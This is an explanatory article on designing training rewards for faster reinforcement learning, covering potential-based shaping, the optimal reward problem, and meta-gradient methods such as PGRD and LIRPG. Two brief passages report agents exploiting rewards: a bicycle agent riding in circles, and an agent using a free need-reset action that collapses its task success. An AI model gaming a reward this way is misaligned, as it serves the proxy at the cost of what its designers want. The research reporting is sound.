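# Reward design as bilevel optimization of learning speed

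## What does it mean to design a reward for learning speed?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. A person usually writes the reward to describe the task, such as 1 for winning the game and 0 for everything else. Such a reward can describe the task perfectly and still be very hard to learn from.

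Designing a reward for learning speed means choosing a training reward so that the agent becomes good at the task sooner. The original task reward is still used to judge the agent. People have long written such training rewards by hand, but bilevel methods find them by optimization. An inner level trains the agent on a candidate reward, and an outer level changes the candidate according to how well the agent then does at the real task.

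### States, values and two ways of learning

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities of landing in a next state s′ after taking a in s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its discounted return is

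r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return from s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes a and follows the policy after that. A star marks the best achievable values, V∗ and Q∗, and these satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next.

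Q-learning turns this equation into an algorithm. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), and after each step it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy itself, through parameters θ that are typically the weights of a neural network. With J(θ) for the expected return of the policy, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ G ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ],

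where G is the return from that action onward. Each update makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them.

### Why a correct reward can be slow

Suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3. Going right in cell 3 ends the episode (one run of the task) with reward 1. Every other move gives reward 0, and going left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

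Suppose a Q-learner starts here with all its entries at 0. In the first episode, only the last move changes an entry, because every earlier move had a reward of 0 and led to a cell whose entries were also 0. If the agent then walks straight to the exit each time, cell 2 gets a positive entry in the second episode and cell 1 in the third. In a corridor of 100 cells, the first cell would not get one until the hundredth episode. For the simple policy-gradient learner above, the estimated gradient is 0 as long as every return is 0, so the policy does not change.

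In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) separates the difficulties of sparse and delayed rewards. With sparse rewards, the agent may act at random for a very long time before it receives a nonzero reward. When the reward comes late, the agent cannot easily tell which of its many actions earned it. In the worst case, learning slows exponentially with the length of the delay. For example, if every left move in the corridor sent the agent back to cell 1, an agent that chose its moves by coin flip would get through 20 cells in one unbroken run about once in a million tries.

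The corridor's reward describes the task correctly, but it is poor at helping the agent learn. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes reward that defines the task from reward that serves as "bread crumbs" for learning it efficiently. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction, between a reward that captures the designer's preferences over behaviour and one that improves the agent's learning dynamics.

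A designer can use one reward function to judge an agent and another to train it. The *task reward* defines what the designer wants, and the designer ultimately uses it to judge the agent. The agent learns from the *training reward*, which is often the task reward plus an extra term. That term is called a *shaping reward* if it is a hint, usually from a person, or an *intrinsic reward* if the learning system produces it for itself. This split assumes that the task reward describes the task correctly, and tuning the training reward cannot fix a task reward that doesn't. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state can express what the designer wants.

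### Hints that leave the best policy alone

A careless hint can change what the agent ends up doing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recalls a bicycle-riding agent that earned reward for driving towards its goal, paid no penalty for driving away, and learned to ride in circles. The slides take their title from the paper that settled which hints are safe, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Pick any function Φ of the state, call it a potential, and add to each transition the shaping reward

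F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem is that r + F and r have exactly the same optimal policies. This is the strong form of *policy invariance*. The weaker form requires only that every policy optimal under the training reward also be optimal under the task reward. Conversely, any change of reward other than adding an F of this form or rescaling by a positive factor may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment.

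The theorem holds because the added terms telescope. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The other intermediate terms cancel in the same way, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets Φ to 0 in states that end the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the γᵀΦ(s_T) term shrinks to 0 as long as Φ is bounded. The agent's choices don't affect its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop may still give positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total shaping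 reward by looping.

The same result follows from the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, whose solution is Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of actions does not change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for the values of any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

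In the corridor, the optimal values of the cells are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The table shows what the agent receives when the designer uses these values as the potential, and when the designer mistakenly reverses them to 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

| Cell | Task reward (right / left) | Shaped with the optimal values (right / left) | Shaped with the backwards potential (right / left) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.081 | −0.19 / −0.1 |
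| 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −0.171 | −0.171 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / −0.19 | 0.19 / 0 |

With the optimal values as the potential, moving right always gives a reward of 0 and moving left always gives a penalty equal to the long-run value it loses. In cell 2 of the original problem, going left is worth 0.729 and going right is worth 0.9, so the penalty is 0.171. Because the penalty is immediate, a Q-learner that starts from zeros needs to try left once in each cell, and from then on its highest entry in every cell is the correct action. Devidze states the general result that, with V∗ as the potential, the action that is best in the long run also has the highest immediate reward.

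Anyone who knows V∗ has already solved the task, but a rough estimate of it can still help a lot. One of Ng, Harada and Russell's test problems is a grid where an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. A sensible estimate of a cell's value is minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempt makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress. They report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

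Under the backwards potential in the last column of the table, "always right" is still the only optimal policy, as the theorem guarantees. But in cells 1 and 2 the immediate reward now favours going left, and a learner has to overcome this before it learns that the exit is worth reaching. Invariance therefore concerns where learning ends, not how long it takes. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, make the same point: a change of reward that preserves the order of policies can still make learning easier or harder. There is much less theory about learning speed. Bahrpeyma's review finds only partial results on when shaping helps, one of which ties learning time to the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward.

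Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a table-based learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts at the potential. A potential therefore supplies prior knowledge in the same way as initial values do. In the corridor, shaping with the optimal values is equivalent to starting both entries for each cell at its optimal value (0.81, 0.9 or 1). The two learners also behave identically if their action choices depend only on the differences between entries within a state. The equivalence is not guaranteed with neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably improved the effect of shaping.

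### The two levels

Potentials are one family of training rewards, and a designer may search through any other. Write r_φ for a training reward with adjustable parameters φ (unrelated to the potential Φ). The parameters could be a table of numbers, the weights of a network, or the coefficients on a handful of hints. The bilevel problem is

choose φ to maximize J(θ(φ)), where θ(φ) is what the learner reaches when it trains on r_φ.

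Here J includes only task reward, so the training reward affects J only through the policy it produces. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) treats the inner problem as a constraint on the outer one. The outer level can use any reward, but the policy must solve the learning problem under that reward. This is hard in large part because standard methods for bilevel optimization rely on convexity, which rules out local optima that are not global, and the discounted return is not a convex function of the policy.

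The problem depends on what "reaches" means. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) defines the inner level's result as the optimal policy for the parameterized reward, under a version of optimality that keeps the policy slightly random. This definition is natural, and it removes speed from the problem. In the corridor, a learner trained to the end arrives at "always right" under all three columns of the table, with a task return of 0.81 from cell 1. An outer level that uses only this return cannot rank the best potential above the backwards one. To do so, it must evaluate the learner before training ends or measure something else.

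### What the outer level can measure

Papers use four main outer objectives, and they differ a lot in how much they have to do with speed.

The simplest outer objective is the task return of the finished policy. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this. The agent trains on the shaped reward in one set of environments, and the outer level scores the resulting policy on validation levels that the agent has not trained on. This score is meant to favor policies that generalize, and it does not directly measure learning speed. Speed can still affect it indirectly. If training stops at a fixed budget that is too small for the agent to finish learning with a slow reward, a reward that speeds up learning also produces a better policy.

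A second choice is the task return after the learner's next update. Zheng, Oh and Singh train the policy for one step on the sum of task reward and intrinsic reward, which takes θ to θ′, and then adjust the intrinsic reward to increase the task return of θ′. This measures learning speed over only one update. A reward that makes the agent explore for fifty episodes scores poorly after one update, even if the exploration later leads to a large return. Zheng and colleagues (2020) call the objective "myopic" for this reason.

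That paper's own objective is the lifetime return, the task reward summed over the whole of training from the first step to the last:

G_life = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T, with T the number of steps in the agent's lifetime.

Lifetime return belongs to the optimal reward problem, the search for the reward under which a given learner earns the most task reward. Of the four objectives, it arguably measures learning speed most directly. In one of the paper's tasks, a lifetime is 200 episodes. Suppose two learners each score 0 per episode until they solve the task and 1 per episode afterwards, with no discounting. If one solves it after 20 episodes and the other after 150, their lifetime returns are 180 and 50, even though their final policies are equally good.

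The sum depends on final performance as well as learning speed, though. Over a lifetime of 200 episodes, a learner that immediately settles for 0.7 per episode collects 140, while one that reaches a perfect policy after 100 episodes collects 100. Over 400 episodes, the first collects 280 and the second 300. The length of the lifetime therefore determines how much final performance the designer gives up for faster learning. A separate question is whether a reward tuned this way preserves the behaviour the designer wanted.

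The fourth objective, an informativeness score, requires no learner. It measures how directly a reward shows which action is best, and its users hope that learning speed follows. Devidze compares two gaps between the best action and each alternative: the true long-run gap under the task reward, and the gap that appears when the agent looks only a few steps ahead under the training reward. One version of the score subtracts a penalty wherever the short-range gap is smaller than the true one. When the agent looks only at immediate reward, the short-range gap in the unshaped corridor is too small by 0.081 in cell 1 and by 0.171 in cell 2, for a score of −0.252. Shaping with the optimal values scores 0, the maximum, and the backwards potential scores −0.513. The score therefore distinguishes, without any training runs, three rewards that could not be distinguished by the finished policy. However,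 the designer has to know an optimal policy beforehand, and the score does not account for the learner's step size, way of exploring, or existing knowledge.

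## Why would an agent do better with a reward other than the true one?

The optimal reward problem is specific to one learner, unlike an informativeness score. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) took the idea for this problem from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal learns from things like food, pain and novelty.

Fix a learning agent A, a set R of candidate rewards, a distribution P over environments E, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history h. An optimal reward is

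r∗ = argmax over r in R of E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), E⟩} [ F(h) ],

where ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the distribution of histories that arises when A learns from r in E. In words: draw an environment, let the agent live in it while learning from r, score that life, and pick the r with the highest average score. If F adds up the task reward, the score is the lifetime return.

If R contains the task reward, the optimal reward cannot do worse than the task reward, because the search could have picked that one. The definition doesn't explain when or why another reward does strictly better.

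### What the searches found

The first experiment, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between environments but stay fixed during a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Fitness rises by one on every step when the agent is not hungry, and eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh, Lewis and Barto let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They simulated a Q-learner under 3,240 such rewards, using the best learning rate and exploration rate for each reward from a coarse grid of values.

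The best reward was −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for fed and not thirsty. So a hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst doesn't count toward fitness. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for longer, but it ate fewer meals.

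The small negative rewards also matter because they encourage the agent to explore. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.01 forever is worth −1, so if the values in the table start near 0, they are too high for actions the agent hasn't tried, and the agent tries them. The simplest version of the task reward, positive when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, doesn't have this effect, and it did very badly.

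In the second experiment, the food is in two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one condition, closed boxes always hold food. In the other, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and no food appears in the first 10,000, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness. Of the roughly 54,000 rewards searched, the best for this second condition penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 on most steps but by only 0.01 when a box was half open. The agent so rewarded learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and it ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Under the best hunger-only reward, the agent had to learn about boxes after food appeared.

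*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) adds a forager that plans with a model it learns. It lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. After each meal a new worm appears in a different corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on it. The candidate rewards combined a term for eating with a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Over 10,000 steps the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms with the task reward, 60.5 when it moved at random, and 408.7 with the best reward found, which weighted recency at 0.989 and eating at 0.147.

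The best reward also depends on how long the agent lives. In the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) gave a Q-learner a choice between eating worms, worth 0.04, and fish, worth 1. To eat worms, the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, it must carry a worm across the grid without eating it on the way. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

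For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward favored eating bait and heavily penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. In that range, the agent has time to discover fishing but not to benefit from it. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward penalized bait and favored fish. With the task reward, even after Sorg tuned a constant added to it, fishing became the main strategy only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps. More random exploration moved the switch to longer lifetimes, because the agent tended to eat its bait before it reached the fish. When left running past 25,000 steps, an agent with the reward tuned for that lifetime kept eating bait, and the agent with the 26,000-step reward soon overtook it.

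### The argument from boundedness

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward helps because the agent is bounded, meaning that something stops it from finding the behaviour that earns the most task reward. Hardware and the choice of algorithm restrict a designer to some set Θ of agents. Without those restrictions the designer could choose from Θ̄, the set of all mappings from histories to actions. The best task performance in each case obeys

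Θ with the task reward ≤ Θ with a designed reward ≤ Θ̄.

The last term is the same whichever reward the agent uses, because Θ̄ contains a mapping from histories to actions that earns the most task reward, and no training reward can improve on it. An unbounded agent therefore gains nothing from reward design. All this follows more or less from the definitions, but the paper needs experiments, five in all, to test whether the first inequality is strict for agents that people actually build.

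The first uses the same three corridors but lets the agent see the worm. The agent plans d steps ahead, and from the worst position it must look 8 steps ahead to find any reward. With a smaller d it often finds no reward in range, so all actions look equal and it wanders. The recency bonus makes it sweep the corridors instead. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent acts randomly whatever the reward, and at depth 8 or more the task reward already produces optimal behaviour. Between those depths the designed reward helped a great deal, at some depths as much as planning two steps further ahead.

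In the next three experiments, the agent could plan ahead without limit, but its model of the world was wrong. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps.

| What the agent's model gets wrong | Random actions | Task reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no memory of where it has already looked for the unseen worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 (tracks where the worm can be) |
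| Cannot tell two cells of a dark room apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 (best route around the room) |
| Cannot represent a wind that depends on where the worm is | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 (best route around the fan) |

The blind forager in the first row has a model that keeps predicting worms where it once found them, so under the task reward it returns to the same spot and eats fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. In the dark room, the agent with the task reward keeps walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. For the dark room and the wind, the best reward penalized places where the model's predictions had been wrong and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions so that the agent would build a model. With this reward, the agent took the longer route.

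In the fifth experiment, a Q-learner had to swing up a two-link arm in Acrobot, a standard test problem. It was scored on the number of steps it needed to complete 50 episodes. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip reduced that number at every resolution of the value function except the coarsest.

Only the Acrobot experiment measures learning speed. Sorg writes in his thesis that he chose long-run average reward for the foraging tests so that speed would not matter. A designed reward can thus compensate for too little training time or for a defect that no amount of training would fix.

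Potential-based shaping can help with some permanent defects. If an agent looks only a few steps ahead, the shaping terms along its plan cancel except at the two ends, so the potential of the last state serves as an estimate of the value beyond the horizon. Shaping cannot help the blind forager, because that agent computes an optimal plan inside its own faulty model. The invariance theorem applies inside that model too, so every potential leaves the same plans optimal. Singh and colleagues conclude that such an agent needs a reward that permanently changes its behaviour, which shaping by design does not do.

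### The agent's limits or the environment's?

The planning-depth experiment is the clearest evidence for the boundedness argument because only the agent changes, and the gain from using a different reward disappears exactly when the agent's planning depth is no longer limited.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, also held the task fixed and changed the learner. They scored 5,196 rewards on a 200-step version of Hungry-Thirsty. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the rewards' new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one. They also asked 30 experts to choose a reward and a learning algorithm for the task, and 68% ended up with a reward overfitted to their own algorithm or settings. These results support the claim that a good reward is good for a particular agent, so a designer who changes the learner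 may have to search for a reward again.

Sorg and colleagues also ran the converse test, keeping the agent the same and swapping rewards between two environments, the dark room and the wind. In the wind, the agent earned 0.0782 with the reward tuned for the dark room and 0.0806 with the reward tuned for the wind. In the dark room, it did equally well with either reward. A penalty for model error seems to address a weakness the agent has in both environments. Sorg and colleagues built both environments themselves and call this a small and preliminary illustration.

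Still, a limit hurts an agent's performance only in an environment that exposes it. The agent in these two tests uses a model whose assumptions fit the original corridors with a visible worm, so it would have no model error worth avoiding there.

The benefit in Hungry-Thirsty is harder to attribute to the agent's limits. The thirst penalty encodes the fact that an agent in these environments must drink in order to eat. The search found this by simulating thousands of lifetimes, and the learner starts with it built into its reward. More computing power alone wouldn't have given a new agent that fact. The argument still covers this case, but only because Sorg's unbounded agent is the best mapping *for the given environment*, so it has every useful fact built in. "Bounded" then includes ignorance as well as lack of computation. The distinction matters in practice because knowledge built into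 a reward can become wrong when the environment changes.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) shows that adding a single action to an environment can make a helpful reward harmful. The reward, found by search, had twelve adjustable numbers and rewarded the agent for reducing four "needs", which it did by seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. On a task not used in the search, the agent did better with this reward than with the task reward alone, though it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. Metoyer then added a free action to one of the original tasks that reset all four needs to zero, earning the agent an immediate reward. With the same learning algorithm, this action cut the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136, below what the agent achieved with the task reward alone.

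### Evolution as the outer level

In the evolutionary reading, natural selection is the outer level and an animal's lifetime of learning is the inner one. The training reward is whatever the animal finds rewarding, and the task reward corresponds to reproductive success. Singh and colleagues use this to explain behaviour that puzzled psychologists, such as hungry rats that would rather explore than eat, and monkeys that work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. On their account, evolution made exploring and manipulating things rewarding because both helped ancestors reproduce, just as opening empty boxes helped the agent that later found food in them.

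They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating is more directly linked to reproduction than play is, but both merely predict it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly distinguishes an organism's terminal goal, surviving long enough to replicate, from the instrumental goals that serve it, such as a bacterium regulating its temperature and acidity.

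The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had earlier reached a view close to the boundedness argument. If people fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world, evolution would do best to make them value only descendants. Since they don't, it does better by making them value intermediate things such as food and sex. Sorg cites their example of people fearing a snake even when they know it is harmless. The fear is useful because people are bad at telling snakes apart and learning by experience can kill them.

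The simulations show that selection *could* favour such rewards. They are weaker evidence that it did, because the researchers specified the fitness function, chose which features a reward could depend on, and searched for rewards by near-exhaustive simulation.

### Charging the agent for the search

Testing 54,000 candidate rewards for one 10,000-step lifetime each takes 540 million steps, all to improve a single lifetime of 10,000 steps. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call a result *weak mitigation* if some reward makes the same agent do better than the task reward does, regardless of how that reward was found. All the results from 2009 and 2010 are weak mitigation. The search can still be worthwhile if many agents reuse the reward.

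*Strong mitigation* charges for the search. Let A(θ) be an agent with an adjustable setting θ, such as planning depth, and let C be an added component that looks for good rewards while the agent runs. With U for expected average task reward and τ for the computing time allowed per decision, strong mitigation holds when

max { U(C + A(θ)) : cost(C + A(θ)) ≤ τ } > max { U(A(θ)) : cost(A(θ)) ≤ τ }.

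A shallow planner that uses part of its time to improve its reward performs better than the deepest planner that can run in the same total time. Bratman and colleagues tried several methods for improving the reward, including online gradient ascent.

In a small foraging world with planning depths from 3 to 11, agents that searched for a reward did better than plain planning when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds of computing time per decision. With more time, plain planning did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal, as the boundedness argument predicts. The scores account for the steps the agent spent learning its reward, but not for the human work of choosing which features the reward could depend on. One of those features was the distance to the food, which gave the agent a strong hint.

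In a larger foraging world, planners that sampled possible futures benefited from reward search when they had a correct model and up to about 8 milliseconds per decision. When they had to learn the model, they did better with reward search at every setting tested. In a taxi task with a correct model, a component that learned which reward to use in which state helped when the agent had less than about 4 milliseconds per decision, but one that looked for a single fixed reward did poorly. When the taxi agent also had to learn its model, the state-dependent version failed too, perhaps because the agent it was choosing rewards for kept changing.

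The largest test was the board game Othello, played against a fixed opponent. At the setting that required the most computation, reward search nearly doubled the time per move. But given the same time per move, an agent that ran fewer and shallower simulations with a learned reward won more often than one that used all its time to plan for the win.

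## How can a reward be tuned through the agent's own learning updates?

A gradient method computes how the task return would change if a reward parameter changed slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that increases the return. The reward affects the task return only through the agent's behaviour, so the method must differentiate through the process that turns reward into behaviour. This process is the planner in a planning agent and the learning update in a learning agent. An exhaustive search doesn't need this derivative because it treats the agent as a black box.

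### Through a planner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, took the planning agent first. Their algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), improves the reward during a single lifetime. The agent has a model T of the world and a training reward r_φ, and it scores each action by looking d steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = r_φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q_{d−1}(s′, b), with Q₀ = r_φ.

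The sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions b. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(τQ_d(s, a)), where τ sets how strongly it prefers actions with high scores. These probabilities change smoothly with φ, and φ determines the whole policy when the model and planner are fixed. Sorg and colleagues therefore treat the reward's parameters as policy parameters and apply an ordinary policy gradient to them.

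That requires the derivative of a plan, which has almost the same form as the plan itself:

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇r_φ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b∗),

where b∗ is the highest-scoring action in s′. Take the three-cell corridor again, with one adjustable reward for each cell and action and an agent that plans with d = 1. In cell 2, its score for going right is r_φ(2, right) + 0.9 r_φ(3, right), as long as right has the higher reward in cell 3. Raising the reward for going right in cell 3 by 0.1 therefore raises this score by 0.09.

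After each action the agent updates a running trace z and then the reward:

z ← μz + ∇_φ log π(a | s), and φ ← φ + α(r z − cφ).

Here r is the task reward, μ controls how slowly the trace fades, α is the step size, and c is a constant that pulls the parameters towards zero. When task reward arrives, the update strengthens the parts of the training reward that made the recent actions more likely.

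Sorg and colleagues prove that φ converges with probability 1 to the stable resting points of this process, which are typically close to local optima of the long-run task reward. The theorem requires c > 0, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, a fixed model, and long-run behaviour that does not depend on the starting state. It also assumes that the agent never lands exactly on a point where the policy has no derivative, such as some ties between actions. It does not guarantee the best possible reward or bound the time to convergence. The experiments did not meet these conditions, because Sorg and colleagues set c to 0 and kept α constant, and in two of the four experiments the agent learned its model as it went. They limited the reward and its parameters to between −1 and 1 to keep the reward from growing.

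Most of the tests used a version of the three-corridor foraging world. In the first test, the worm was visible, and agents that planned 0 to 6 steps ahead ran for 5,000 steps. As in the earlier planning-depth experiment, changing the reward stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough ahead to foresee reaching the worm, here at depth 6. When the reward had a separate entry for every state and action, agents of every depth approached the best possible rate. With a more compact reward based on recency bonuses, agents that planned 3 to 5 steps ahead approached that rate sooner, but agents that planned fewer steps ahead levelled off below it.

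In the second test, the agent's model left out the walls between the corridors. In theory a reward table can correct for this. For any scores C(s, a) that would produce good behaviour, setting

r_φ(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max C(s′, b)

makes an infinitely deep planner compute exactly those scores, however wrong T is. In practice, agents of every depth did reach the best rate, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. PGRD also improved performance when the worm was hidden and in the Acrobot arm task. In the first test, Sorg and colleagues chose the best step size and trace setting separately for each depth, so the curves leave out the lifetimes that this tuning used.

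### Through one policy update

PGRD trains only the reward and needs an agent that plans. Zheng and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to an agent that learns its policy by gradient ascent. Their algorithm, LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient), updates the policy's parameters θ and the reward's parameters φ together over a single lifetime.

Write u_φ(s, a) for the intrinsic reward and w for its weight. The training return from time t onward is

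G_train = Σ γ^(i−t) [ r_i + w u_φ(s_i, a_i) ],

summed over times i from t onward. The inner level makes an ordinary policy-gradient update with this return:

θ′ = θ + α G_train ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The outer level judges the new policy by J(θ′), which counts only task reward. Since φ affects J only through θ′, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient as a product:

dJ(θ′)/dφ = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · dθ′/dφ.

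The factor ∇_θ′ J(θ′) is the usual policy gradient, evaluated at the new policy with task reward alone. To find dθ′/dφ, LIRPG differentiates the update. It treats the old θ as a constant, and the task reward doesn't depend on φ, so only the intrinsic terms remain:

dθ′/dφ = αw ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_φ u_φ(s_i, a_i).

Multiplying the two factors gives

dJ(θ′)/dφ = αw [ ∇_θ′ J(θ′) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ] Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_φ u_φ(s_i, a_i).

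The bracket is a single number. It is positive if making the action a_t more likely moves the policy in a direction that increases task return. The outer level raises the intrinsic reward for a_t and the steps that followed it when the bracket is positive, and lowers those rewards when it is negative. The reward update is φ ← φ + β dJ(θ′)/dφ, where β is the outer step size.

Strictly, estimating ∇_θ′ J(θ′) requires a new episode played by the new policy. LIRPG instead reuses the old episode and replaces ∇ log π_θ′(a | s) with ∇π_θ′(a | s) / π_θ(a | s) to correct for the old policy having chosen the actions. If the episode contains no task reward, the estimate is zero and provides no signal for training the intrinsic reward. Treating the old θ as a constant also limits the derivative to one update, which causes the short-sightedness noted earlier.

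The formula contains the derivative of the policy, so it suits only policy-gradient learners. Devidze starts from a similar meta-gradient and simplifies it until it requires only sample runs of the learner's policy, which makes it usable with any algorithm.

### A two-armed bandit

A simple example shows how this gradient changes a reward. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The first gives a task reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The agent pulls the first arm with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and starts at θ = 0, where it is equally likely to pull either arm. The designer adds an intrinsic bonus φ to the first arm.

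The expected training reward is σ(θ)(1 + φ). At θ = 0 the slope of σ is 0.25, so an exact gradient step of size 1 gives

θ′ = 0.25(1 + φ).

The task return of the new policy is its chance of pulling the first arm, σ(θ′). With no bonus, one update raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.562. The meta-gradient is 0.25 times the slope of σ at θ′, or about 0.062, so a small increase in the bonus would make the update raise that chance further.

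| Bonus φ | θ′ | Chance of the good arm after one update | Meta-gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.0615 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.0492 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.0175 |
| 19 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0017 |

The slope of σ is positive everywhere, so the meta-gradient is positive for every φ, though it shrinks as the bonus grows. An outer level that follows this gradient will keep increasing the reward unless something limits it.

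In this problem, increasing the reward has the same effect as raising the learning rate. With step size α the update is θ′ = 0.25α(1 + φ), so a bonus of φ = 3 with a step size of 1 gives the same result as no bonus with a step size of 4. More generally, multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies a plain policy gradient update by that constant. Many optimizers used with neural networks divide the update by the gradient's recent size, which cancels much of this effect.

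Large steps do no harm here because the payoffs are certain. In a noisy problem, they could make the agent commit to an arm that had paid well only by luck. After the update with φ = 19, the agent would try the other arm only about once in 150 pulls, so it would be slow to discover a mistake. The one-step objective does not account for that risk.

LIRPG prevents unlimited growth by passing the intrinsic reward through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. If the bandit's bonus has the same limit, the outer level pushes it to 1 and one update reaches a probability of 0.622. The designer's choice of limit then determines how fast the agent learns. A small limit per step can still allow a large total. In LIRPG's Atari experiments, the largest weight w was 0.05, so the intrinsic reward could add at most 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 0.05 has a discounted total of 5 over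 an endless run. That is five times the largest single game reward, since those experiments clipped each game reward to between −1 and 1.

In problems with more states, an intrinsic reward can both change the size of a step and give earlier feedback, as shaping did in the corridor. Comparing learning curves alone cannot separate the benefit of earlier feedback from that of a better effective learning rate.

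### Atari games and delayed rewards

Zheng and colleagues first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari video games. They chose games where A2C, a standard policy-gradient learner, was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. Each learner had five runs of 50 million steps per game. A2C used the same settings with and without LIRPG.

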